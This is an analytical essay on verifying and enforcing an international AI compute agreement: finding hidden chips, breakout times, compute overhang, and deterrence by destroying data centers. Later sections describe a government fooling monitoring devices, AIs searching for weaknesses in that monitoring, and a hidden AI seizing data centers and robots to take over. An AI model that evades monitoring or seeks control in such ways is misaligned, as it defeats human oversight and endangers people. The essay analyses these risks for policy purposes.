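The structure of the industry strongly supports most of the 98.5 percent figure. Epoch AI found that five American companies own 71 percent of compute, so the financial records of a few companies cover most of it. The final percentage points are guesswork, because they depend on smaller owners, dishonest resellers and the honesty of a state that may have prepared in advance.

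### Power, pictures and people

Accounting can only tell the coalition that chips may be missing. To find them, it needs evidence about places and people.

Electricity use is the most obvious trace of a hidden project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that this hardware needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. At this rate, a covert project with 500,000 H100e would draw around 330 megawatts, or a fifteenth of New York City's consumption. Older or less efficient chips would need more power for the same compute.

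Power data are more useful for checking individual sites than for detecting hidden compute from world totals. AI was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the total were 30 gigawatts, a 1 percent error would be 300 megawatts, about the covert project's entire demand, so the total would have to be measured far more accurately than that to reveal the project. It would be much simpler for a utility to investigate a building with no known purpose that was drawing 300 megawatts.

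Satellite images show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images show waste heat. Outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of some sites in countries that don't let them in. For example, Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Images can't show what the chips are computing, and an AI data center may look like one that streams films from above, so images are most useful for choosing which buildings to inspect.

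Inspectors must confirm that all the chips at declared sites are still there and are doing only permitted work. They must also be able to visit undeclared sites when something looks suspicious, which many governments would find harder to accept. Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with existing technology, but they would need new technology to check what the chips are doing without exposing company secrets. Options include security features built into chips and separate devices that monitor a chip's network traffic or power draw.

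Much of that equipment doesn't yet exist in a form that anyone has tested against a determined state. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to organizations developing the technology, expects it to take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. That is a small amount for the industry, but the delay is a bigger problem if an agreement has to start quickly. The AI Futures Project itself still lists several of the tools as work to be done, including a retrofit that would let existing data centers serve users but not do research.

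Interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering are available now. A covert project needs engineers, builders, electricians, guards and officials, and any of them might talk. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people know about the project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of informing the coalition in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one informs the coalition that year is 92 percent. With 100 people, it would be 39 percent.

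The people who know about hidden compute probably don't decide independently whether to report it, though. A government would choose them for loyalty, and one arrest could frighten all of them into silence. Rewards, asylum and protection for relatives would do more to encourage reports than just setting up a telephone line.

The AI Futures Project also hopes for two inventions that could greatly improve detection. One is AI that audits a site and reports only whether it complies, so a state could admit the auditor without giving up its secrets. The other is a reliable lie detector that inspectors could use on officials. The team acknowledges that lie detectors have downsides and wants them developed in the open so that no single government controls the technology. One reader of the team's blog finds the prospect of the American and Chinese governments monitoring all compute at least as frightening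 as superintelligence. Even people who are less alarmed might refuse to grant a coalition the powers it would need to find the last percentage point of compute.

### What a clean year is worth

A year of searching in which nothing turns up should make the coalition less suspicious. By how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a covert project exists, and that inspectors would find it in any given year with 90 percent probability. Suppose also that they never raise a false alarm. After one clean year, the probability of a covert project is

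(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4 percent

The numerator is the chance that a project exists and the inspectors missed it. The 0.8 in the denominator is the chance that no project exists.

Repeating the calculation every year is valid only if each search is a fresh chance to find a hidden building. In that case, a second clean year would lower the probability to 0.25 percent, and after five clean years it would be negligible. But inspectors sometimes miss a building for a reason that won't change, such as having no right to enter the site or no record of the type of chip it uses.

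Suppose instead that 5 percent of possible projects are permanently hidden from this kind of search, and that inspectors would find enough of the rest to catch 90 percent of all possible projects in the first year. The first clean year is as informative as before. The second is less informative than before, because half of the projects that could have survived the first search are in the blind spot. Later clean years add almost nothing.

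| Clean years | 90% detection, a fresh attempt each year | 90% in the first year, with a 5% blind spot | 25% detection, a fresh attempt each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

With the blind spot, the probability stays above about 1.2 percent no matter how many years pass. To get below that, the coalition needs a different kind of evidence, such as testimony from a defector, who may know about a building that inspectors can't enter.

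The standard warning from nuclear history is Iraq, which worked on uranium enrichment in undeclared facilities while international inspectors checked its declared nuclear material through the 1980s and found nothing wrong. Some of those facilities were at a site the inspectors were visiting. The program came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. More visits to the same declared rooms would not have found it, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

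The last column of the table uses Epoch's median guess for the share of chip smuggling discovered each year, 25 percent. That may be too pessimistic, because export officials have far fewer powers than a treaty's inspectors would, but no track record supports 90 percent.

The initial 20 percent is equally open to argument. Plan A's scenario gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes this and objects that an agreement would slow American AI whether or not the project succeeded, so China could gain by signing and cheating anyway. The commenter has a point about motive, because a low chance of success doesn't make an attempt unlikely if there is little to lose by failing. The coalition may need severe penalties to deter one.

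Chip accounts are much weaker evidence than inspections. In the example with 20 million chips, the error was 1.1 million. If we treat that error as the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a perfectly balanced account would lower the probability of a hidden stock of 200,000 H100e only from 20 percent to 19.7 percent, because the error could easily hide a stock that small. It would lower the probability of a hidden stock of 2.2 million from 20 percent to about 3 percent. Accounting is therefore useful mainly against very large diversions, and inspectors have to look for smaller ones.

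A search that finds nothing also lowers the expected size of any project that remains hidden, since large projects are easier to find. The supplement's range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, in a world with 200 million. If a hidden project exists and is equally likely to be at either end of that range, its expected size is 1.5 million. Assume that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the small project within a year and a 90 percent chance of finding the large one. If they find nothing in that year, the project is five times as likely to be small as large, and its expected size falls to about 630,000. A small project would usually make slower progress, so finding nothing is reassuring for this reason too.

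False alarms complicate detection. Suppose the inspectors wrongly report a covert project in 5 percent of the years when there isn't one. An alarm in the first year would mean an 82 percent chance that the project is real. An alarm after a year without one would mean only about a one in three chance, because the coalition would already have good reason to think there was no project. Governments would want more proof before acting, and that would take time to collect.

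### Finding it in time

Nuclear safeguards put three of these ideas into rules. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make a bomb. "Timely detection" sets a deadline for noticing that this much is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice within about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready to use, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take longer to turn into a weapon. "Breakout time" is how long a state would take to get enough material for a weapon once it decided to. Negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to about a year.

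An enforcement coalition would need the same three quantities, with compute in place of uranium. The agreement works against a covert project only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

All of these times count from the start of the violation, so they include the period before the inspectors know about it. Response time includes confirming the evidence, agreeing on what to do and stopping the project.

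If a leading lab is one year away from the dangerous capability, a project with a thirtieth of its compute has a breakout time of about 11 years under the power law with a = 0.7. The AI Futures Project's current best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute slows an intelligence explosion sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5-fold to 8-fold. Using that guess instead gives a breakout time of about 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22 years across the interval. A stolen model could reduce the breakout time to months.

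The table shows the chance of finding the project early enough if the response takes six months. The detection rates are again invented, with no blind spot and the same chance of discovery every month. The breakout times are for a rival with a thirtieth of the lab's compute.

| Work left, at the lab's full speed | Breakout time | Time in which to find the project | Chance at 90% detection a year | Chance at 50% a year |
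|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 years | 10.5 years | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 months | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 99% | 78% |
| 1 month | 11 months | 5 months | 62% | 25% |

When breakout takes a decade, even mediocre inspectors will probably be in time, and the main worry is the blind spot. But good inspectors fail more than a third of the time when breakout takes less than a year. A coalition that lets its own models get close to the dangerous capability therefore needs faster detection as well as better security against theft.

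Six months may be an optimistic response time. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, and the United Nations Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the site was revealed. A coalition that took that long to act against a covert AI project would be too late in every row of the table except the first. It could save time by agreeing in advance what evidence is enough to act on and how it would respond, up to destroying a violator's data centers.

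The analogy with nuclear safeguards holds for the timing condition but not for the evidence inspectors can collect. Inspectors can use a cloth to pick up microscopic particles left by uranium enrichment and trace them in a laboratory years later. An AI training run leaves heat and a record of electricity use, which look much the same for permitted work.

The significant quantity is a bigger difficulty because, for compute, it keeps falling as algorithms improve. In the worked example, the better chip account had an error of 450,000 H100e, already 12 times the 37,000 H100e that a coalition could leave a rival and still achieve a ten-year delay. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, that limit would fall to about 150 H100e after five years.

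Searches for power use would also get harder as the limit falls. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 37,000 H100e draw about 26 megawatts, as a sizable factory might, while 150 draw about 100 kilowatts, which no survey of the electricity grid would pick out. Small programs may get much less than the full benefit of new algorithms, in which case the limit would fall more slowly. But inspectors who meet their detection goal in the first year of an agreement will need a stricter goal every year after.

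## What changes when compute grows or a party breaks the agreement openly

Under Plan A, the world's chip stock keeps growing. Around 2030, when AI is close to automating its own research, the coalition stops most software progress but lets companies keep building data centers that both governments can inspect. According to one of the scenario's supplements, quoted in Forethought's critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 (0.7 orders of magnitude) and by 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040 (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude).

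By the start of 2033 the world would have roughly 100 times as much compute as in 2030. By 2040 it would have about 100 times more again, or 10,000 times in all. (At the two ends of the later range, the total would be 2,500 or 40,000 times.)

### Why let compute grow

The AI Futures Project thinks bigger computers are a safer route to more capable AI than cleverer algorithms, and Forethought mostly agrees. A developer with plenty of chips can run a very large model that reasons in ordinary text, which people can read, while one short of chips has to get more out of a small model, perhaps by letting it reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read.

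Growth also shrinks a covert project's share of the world's compute. If the total grew a hundredfold from its level at the start of 2029, to 20 billion H100e, the share held by the scenario's covert project would fall from 0.25 percent to 0.0025 percent.

The covert project would be no slower, but the coalition would have larger models. To match them with the same chips as before, the project would need software 100 times better. At Davidson and Houlden's median pace, a leading lab with fully automated research would take about six months to improve its software that much. The covert project, working at an eleventh of the lab's speed, would take nearly six years.

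This only helps if the new chips stay where inspectors can see them. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the plan's verification target is 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 percent of compute. The other 0.1 percent of 20 billion H100e would be 20 million, more than the 15 million that a leading lab seems to have for research before the deal. Unverified chips aren't necessarily hidden, but the target would be too loose by 2033, even though it sounds very strict in 2029.

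### The overhang

An agreement may not last long enough for any of this to help. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The chips that the coalition allows for slow, inspected work are a compute overhang, because all of them could go into a race if Plan A's deal failed.

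Forethought warns that Plan A could hold off an intelligence explosion while compute keeps growing, which would make a later one much faster. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* attributes this worry to Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Davidson and Houlden's growth model. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. By that estimate, a hundred times the compute makes it 25 times faster, and 10,000 times the compute makes it about 600 times faster.

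The table shows how long an explosion would take if it would have taken a year with 2030's compute. It also includes the project's more recent best guess (six times) and the ends of its 80 percent interval.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Deal fails in 2033 (100 times the compute) | Deal fails in 2040 (10,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
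| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 deserve very little trust because they extend a guess about the effect of one tenfold change in compute to four such changes in a row. Kokotajlo speaks of one or perhaps two orders of magnitude of extra compute when a deal fails, which would mean a speed-up of 5 to 25 times.

Forbidden algorithms would pile up along with chips. Plan A requires companies to publish even the algorithms it forbids them to use, so a government that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once. If they made a tenfold difference to efficiency, the 25-fold speed-up of 2033 would become about 125-fold.

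Before the deal, only a few companies had enough compute to start a fast intelligence explosion, but more companies and countries would have enough during the 2030s. Each might fear that another would start one in secret and win within a week, which would give it a reason to start first.

The harm from the overhang depends on what would have happened without an agreement. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent any explosion, and puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, has much more to lose. Even without an explosion, if the extra chips made research 25 times as fast, ten years of ordinary progress would take about five months.

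### Experiments that take a week anyway

One reader of the critique replied that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a lab has. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to find workarounds for nearly all such delays immediately, without time to test them.

In the earlier example, a year's work includes 10 weeks of unavoidable waiting. With 100 times the compute, the other 42 weeks shrink to less than two, so the explosion takes about 12 weeks. With 10,000 times the compute, it takes just over 10 weeks. If only one week is unavoidable, it takes three weeks with 100 times the compute and eight days with 10,000 times.

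The reply is convincing against the one-day figure but much less so against the general worry. Even with 10 weeks of waiting, a party that breaks the agreement in 2033 would reach its goal more than four times as fast as it would have in 2030. Most of the speedup would have happened by 2033, since another seven years of growth shortens the total by only a week and a half.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

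The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with the overhang by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that side's data centers, without bombing either country's home territory. Each country would keep a reserve of chips, about as large as its stock before the deal, out of the other's reach.

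Some readers have ridiculed the proposed data center locations. A critic quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers on the grounds that their country is a soft target. The post's author doesn't think persuading them would be especially hard if the money were good enough. Another reader worried that Mongolia's grid has only about 2 gigawatts, enough for around 3 million H100e at current efficiency. The team replied that power plants would be built alongside the data centers.

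Speed is a more serious problem, because the overhang could cut the breakout time from a year to two weeks. Inspectors who have a 90 percent chance of finding a violation within a year, with the same chance each day, have less than a 9 percent chance of finding it within two weeks. Periodic visits would therefore be nearly useless, and the coalition would need devices that monitor the data centers constantly. The violator would have had years to study those devices.

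Forethought describes how a government might prepare to break the agreement. The government would first find a way to fool the monitoring, then start an intelligence explosion in secret while continually copying the new models and algorithms to a safe location. It would also prepare to defend its own data centers and attack the other side's as soon as anyone noticed. Even if the coalition destroyed the violator's data centers halfway through the intelligence explosion, the violator would have a large head start in the race to rebuild.

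By then governments would also have millions of AIs as capable as human experts, and could use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, but admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring need to look for the same weaknesses.

Destroying the chips in time is also difficult. Cutting off the messages should stop the chips at once, unless the owner has secretly disabled the mechanism. Missiles are the backup, but a violator with much better AI might disrupt the other side's armed forces or fly in troops to defend the data centers. Keeping each country's military well away from the country that hosts its data centers would help.

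The arrangement gets more awkward with a third power. Suppose Europe has caught up, and some of its data centers are within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States then can't destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and has to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the agreement together, and the United States would have no way to stop them.

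### How enforcement changes the shares

Carrying out the threat would also change each party's share of the world's compute. According to the critique's figures for Plan A, in 2040 the United States has 35 percent, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Of the reserves that would survive, the United States has 80 percent, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent, the same shares of compute as before the deal. China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

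If the speed exponent is 0.7 and both sides start from the same software, China's research speed would fall from about two thirds of the American speed to a fifth. A Chinese leader who saw the United States break the agreement would have to order an attack that left China much further behind.

The same figures show what happens to the rest of the coalition when a member breaks away. The speeds below generously assume that the remaining members pool all their chips for research.

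| Who breaks the agreement | Others' share before destruction | Others' share after | Others' research speed relative to the violator's, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80% | 92% | 2.6 times | 5.5 times |
| United States | 65% | 20% | 1.5 times | 0.4 times |
| Everyone else, acting together | 55% | 88% | 1.2 times | 4 times |

Destroying chips strengthens the coalition's position against China, but against the United States it reduces the coalition's share of computing power from a majority to a small minority, too little to keep up even at full speed. A coalition that only wanted to stay ahead would do better to keep its chips and advance faster than the United States, if it could stay united.

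If the reserves are about the size of the stock before the deal, destruction erases nearly all of the 10,000-fold growth in compute, and an intelligence explosion again takes about a year instead of hours or weeks. That delay may well be worth a worse relative position, but only to a government that fears the explosion itself more than losing.

The delay would also be very short if the chip factories survived. Suppose the world has 2 trillion H100e in 2040, 10,000 times the 200 million it had before the deal, and the stock is growing by 58 percent a year, the middle of the later range. The factories would then make about 3 billion H100e a day, enough to replace the entire pre-deal stock in under two hours. So the coalition would also have to destroy the factories and the robots that could quickly build new ones. Plan A puts both in special zones where the other side can reach them. Forethought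 observes that destroying them means destroying most of the physical economy.

If nobody carries out the threat, China does better than it would have without an agreement. It starts the race with more than half as much compute as the United States, instead of a tenth as much, and knows every published algorithm. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory could produce a single global dictator, but still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

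### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Plan A needs each side to believe that the other will attack its data centers. People often compare the plan to nuclear deterrence, but fear of retaliation would discourage those attacks. The United States doesn't launch missiles at Russia because Russia would launch missiles back. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't destroy American data centers, because the United States would destroy Chinese ones.

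A government would carry out the threat to attack if it thought the attack would prevent more harm than it caused. This is true if q, the amount by which the attack lowers the probability of catastrophe, is greater than L, the damage from losing the data centers, factories and robots as a fraction of the damage from the catastrophe. If the losses are a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, the attack has to lower its probability by more than 10 percentage points. But L rises every year as the economy comes to depend on AI, and q is smaller if the violator has already copied its models elsewhere. A president who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous would put q near zero.

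The historical precedents aren't encouraging either. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement recalls that people seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear program, but no president ordered one. Forethought mentions that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

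Small violations would be harder still to punish. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan details how each side can destroy the other's compute but gives almost no procedure for making decisions together. If China ran a training experiment slightly above the agreed limit, the United States could complain or destroy the world's data centers. It would presumably complain, and China would learn how far it could exceed the limit without being punished. Fines or temporary cuts in how many chips a member may run would be more believable responses to most breaches.

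Some of the plan's readers disagree about whether shared fear would be enough to make governments comply. One argues that frightened governments would agree to a lower limit on AI, but each would still gain by going slightly over it. Another replies that countries sometimes honor their commitments even when they don't benefit from doing so, which is true but hard to base a plan on.

Forethought suggests having very reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would wreck the economy. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one within a decade.

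### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had already proposed a looser kind of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, since they would be in danger whether or not the state kept control of its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the situation between the great powers and doesn't depend on a treaty. (Hendrycks complained that Plan A had used a special case of the idea without credit, and the team called this an oversight and promised a citation.)

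The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would read a developer's internal messages, and insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants, and after that bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground. An underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and would not stop insiders. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, to build them far from cities, and to let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service for customers.

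MAIM suits small violations better than Plan A's threat does, because a state can answer a small violation with a small attack. The attacker also doesn't have to lose its own chips. If China managed to disable half of the United States' 35 percent share of compute in 2040 and kept its own 20 percent, it would move slightly ahead of the United States instead of falling to a tenth of its compute. American retaliation could easily undo this lead.

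However, quiet sabotage is a weak way to slow a project. With a speed exponent of 0.7, disabling half of a project's chips slows its research by only 38 percent. To slow it tenfold, the saboteurs would have to disable 96 percent of the chips. Ruining a few long training runs might slow it more, at least until the developer noticed.

According to Longterm Wiki, critics of MAIM at MIRI and the policy research organizations RAND and IAPS have objected that states would struggle to observe one another's progress, that nobody has defined which acts justify an attack, and that attacks could escalate. They also think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, because everyone can recognize a nuclear launch, but an AI project could pass the point of no return through a better algorithm that no outsider knows about. Supporters answer that MAIM describes pressures that exist anyway, and that states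 could build inspections and agreements on top of it.

A large overhang makes both kinds of deterrence harder. Sabotage that takes a month to arrange would work against an intelligence explosion that lasts a year, but not one that lasts two weeks.

### Freezing the hardware

Forethought's alternative reverses Plan A's choice. The coalition would ban new AI chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through better software.

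Suppose a lab is one year of full-speed work from the dangerous capability. If the coalition gets a hundredfold gain from software, doing so uses up about six months of that year, again at Davidson and Houlden's median pace, leaving a member that breaks the agreement six months away. If the gain comes from chips, the whole year of software work remains, but a member that breaks the agreement can do it in about two weeks.

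Covert projects reverse the comparison because software, unlike data centers, can leak to them. Plan A roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress leaks under full publication, in which case a hundredfold gain in software would make each hidden chip about 22 times as useful. If researchers were sealed inside guarded sites and 14 percent leaked, each hidden chip would become only about twice as useful. A coalition that froze hardware would therefore have strong reason to keep its research secret. Forethought also suggests that the coalition favor algorithms that only work at very large scale, and design its software and chips for each other so that the software runs badly on other hardware.

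Forethought isn't sure which route is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. Forethought would start with software because that choice is easier to undo. If the small models couldn't be trusted, the coalition could build more data centers. If the coalition started with hardware and then found that it couldn't verify or enforce the deal, it would have to persuade everyone to destroy extremely valuable equipment. This is a good argument for delaying the buildup by a few years while engineers test the monitoring devices. It is a weaker argument for a permanent freeze, since leaked algorithms can't be recalled either.

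A reader of the critique reaches a similar position from different premises. He thinks today's AI learns new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion soon, but that its profits pay for the chips that would make someone else's breakthrough dangerous. He thinks policy should focus on the chips and the factories that make them.

### Taking the supply chain apart

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to go much further and destroy a large part of the existing AI chips, the advanced factories, the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams so that their practical knowledge disappeared. The commenter guesses that if the agreement failed after that, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading AI systems again, which would leave plenty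 of time to negotiate a new agreement.

China's attempt to build its own lithography machine is the best available test of that guess. *The Economist*, quoted by another commenter, reported that former employees of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, had completed a prototype in China in 2025. It hadn't yet made a working chip, but the government wanted one by 2028. The commenter dates the effort from about 2019, so meeting that target would take about nine years, even with state money and experienced engineers. Ten years therefore looks reasonable, but 20 would require the knowledge to disappear, and a government that expected the agreement to fail would keep copies of the designs.

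The power law shows how each choice would affect the first party to break the agreement. The last two rows exclude the time that party would spend rebuilding.

| Compute at the breakdown, relative to 2030 | How the world might get there | Time for one year's work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | Plan A in 2040, nothing destroyed | 14 hours |
| 100 times | Plan A in 2033, nothing destroyed | 2 weeks |
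| The same | Hardware freeze, or Plan A after destruction | 1 year |
| A tenth | Partial dismantling | 5 years |
| A hundredth | Near-complete dismantling | 25 years |

Research on better chips would slowly undo even a complete stop to AI development. Plan S, the scenario's shutdown variant, lets this research continue. One commenter calls that a mistake, because decades of cheaper chips could make the eventual intelligence explosion faster than if there had been no agreement. He would ban the research and shrink the chip factories.

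The economic cost would be enormous, since the same factories supply other industries. The original commenter guessed that the financial loss would be at most twice that of Plan A, because markets would crash either way. Someone replied that postponing very fast growth for a century must be more than twice as bad as postponing it for a decade. The commenter agreed that this was true for well-informed investors, but still expected the first crash under Plan A to be 30 to 50 percent as big as the crash under the alternative.

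### A hundred thousand hidden chips

The AI Futures Project takes dismantling AI chips seriously, and one of its members says it may be as good as Plan A or better. His main objection concerns covert projects. In a world with 20 billion H100e, a covert project with 100,000 has 1/200,000 of the total, and the coalition's own AI stays far ahead of it. If the world had dismantled its AI chips, the same project might have most of the advanced compute on Earth. The coalition would have no AI of its own, so the project could take the lead just by continuing.

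The commenter who proposed dismantling answers that such a project would be much easier to catch. Once the great powers had blown up their own lithography machines, nobody would doubt that they were serious. He puts the chance that spies would find the project at over 70 percent, and expects the coalition to bomb it soon after. Knowing this, China and the United States probably wouldn't try, and he can't think of anyone else who could hide 100,000 chips. The chips would draw about 70 megawatts at 0.7 kilowatts each, which would be harder to explain in a country with no legal AI data centers.

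The chips would also wear out. The commenter believes that most fail after about five years of use. If a fifth failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, it would have about 11,000 left after ten years and would work at a fifth of its original speed. The owners could slow the decline by storing some chips, but they would then have fewer to use at the start.

He also argues that a cleverer AI would have fewer resources to use in a world without advanced computing. To turn it into military power, its owners would have to build robots, factories and more chips, and everyone would notice. Under Plan A, a hidden AI might only have to plan the seizure of a few percent of the legal data centers, and could then use the robots that already exist. This is a weakness in Plan A, because even 1 percent of 20 billion H100e is 200 million, as much as the whole world has when the scenario's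 deal begins.
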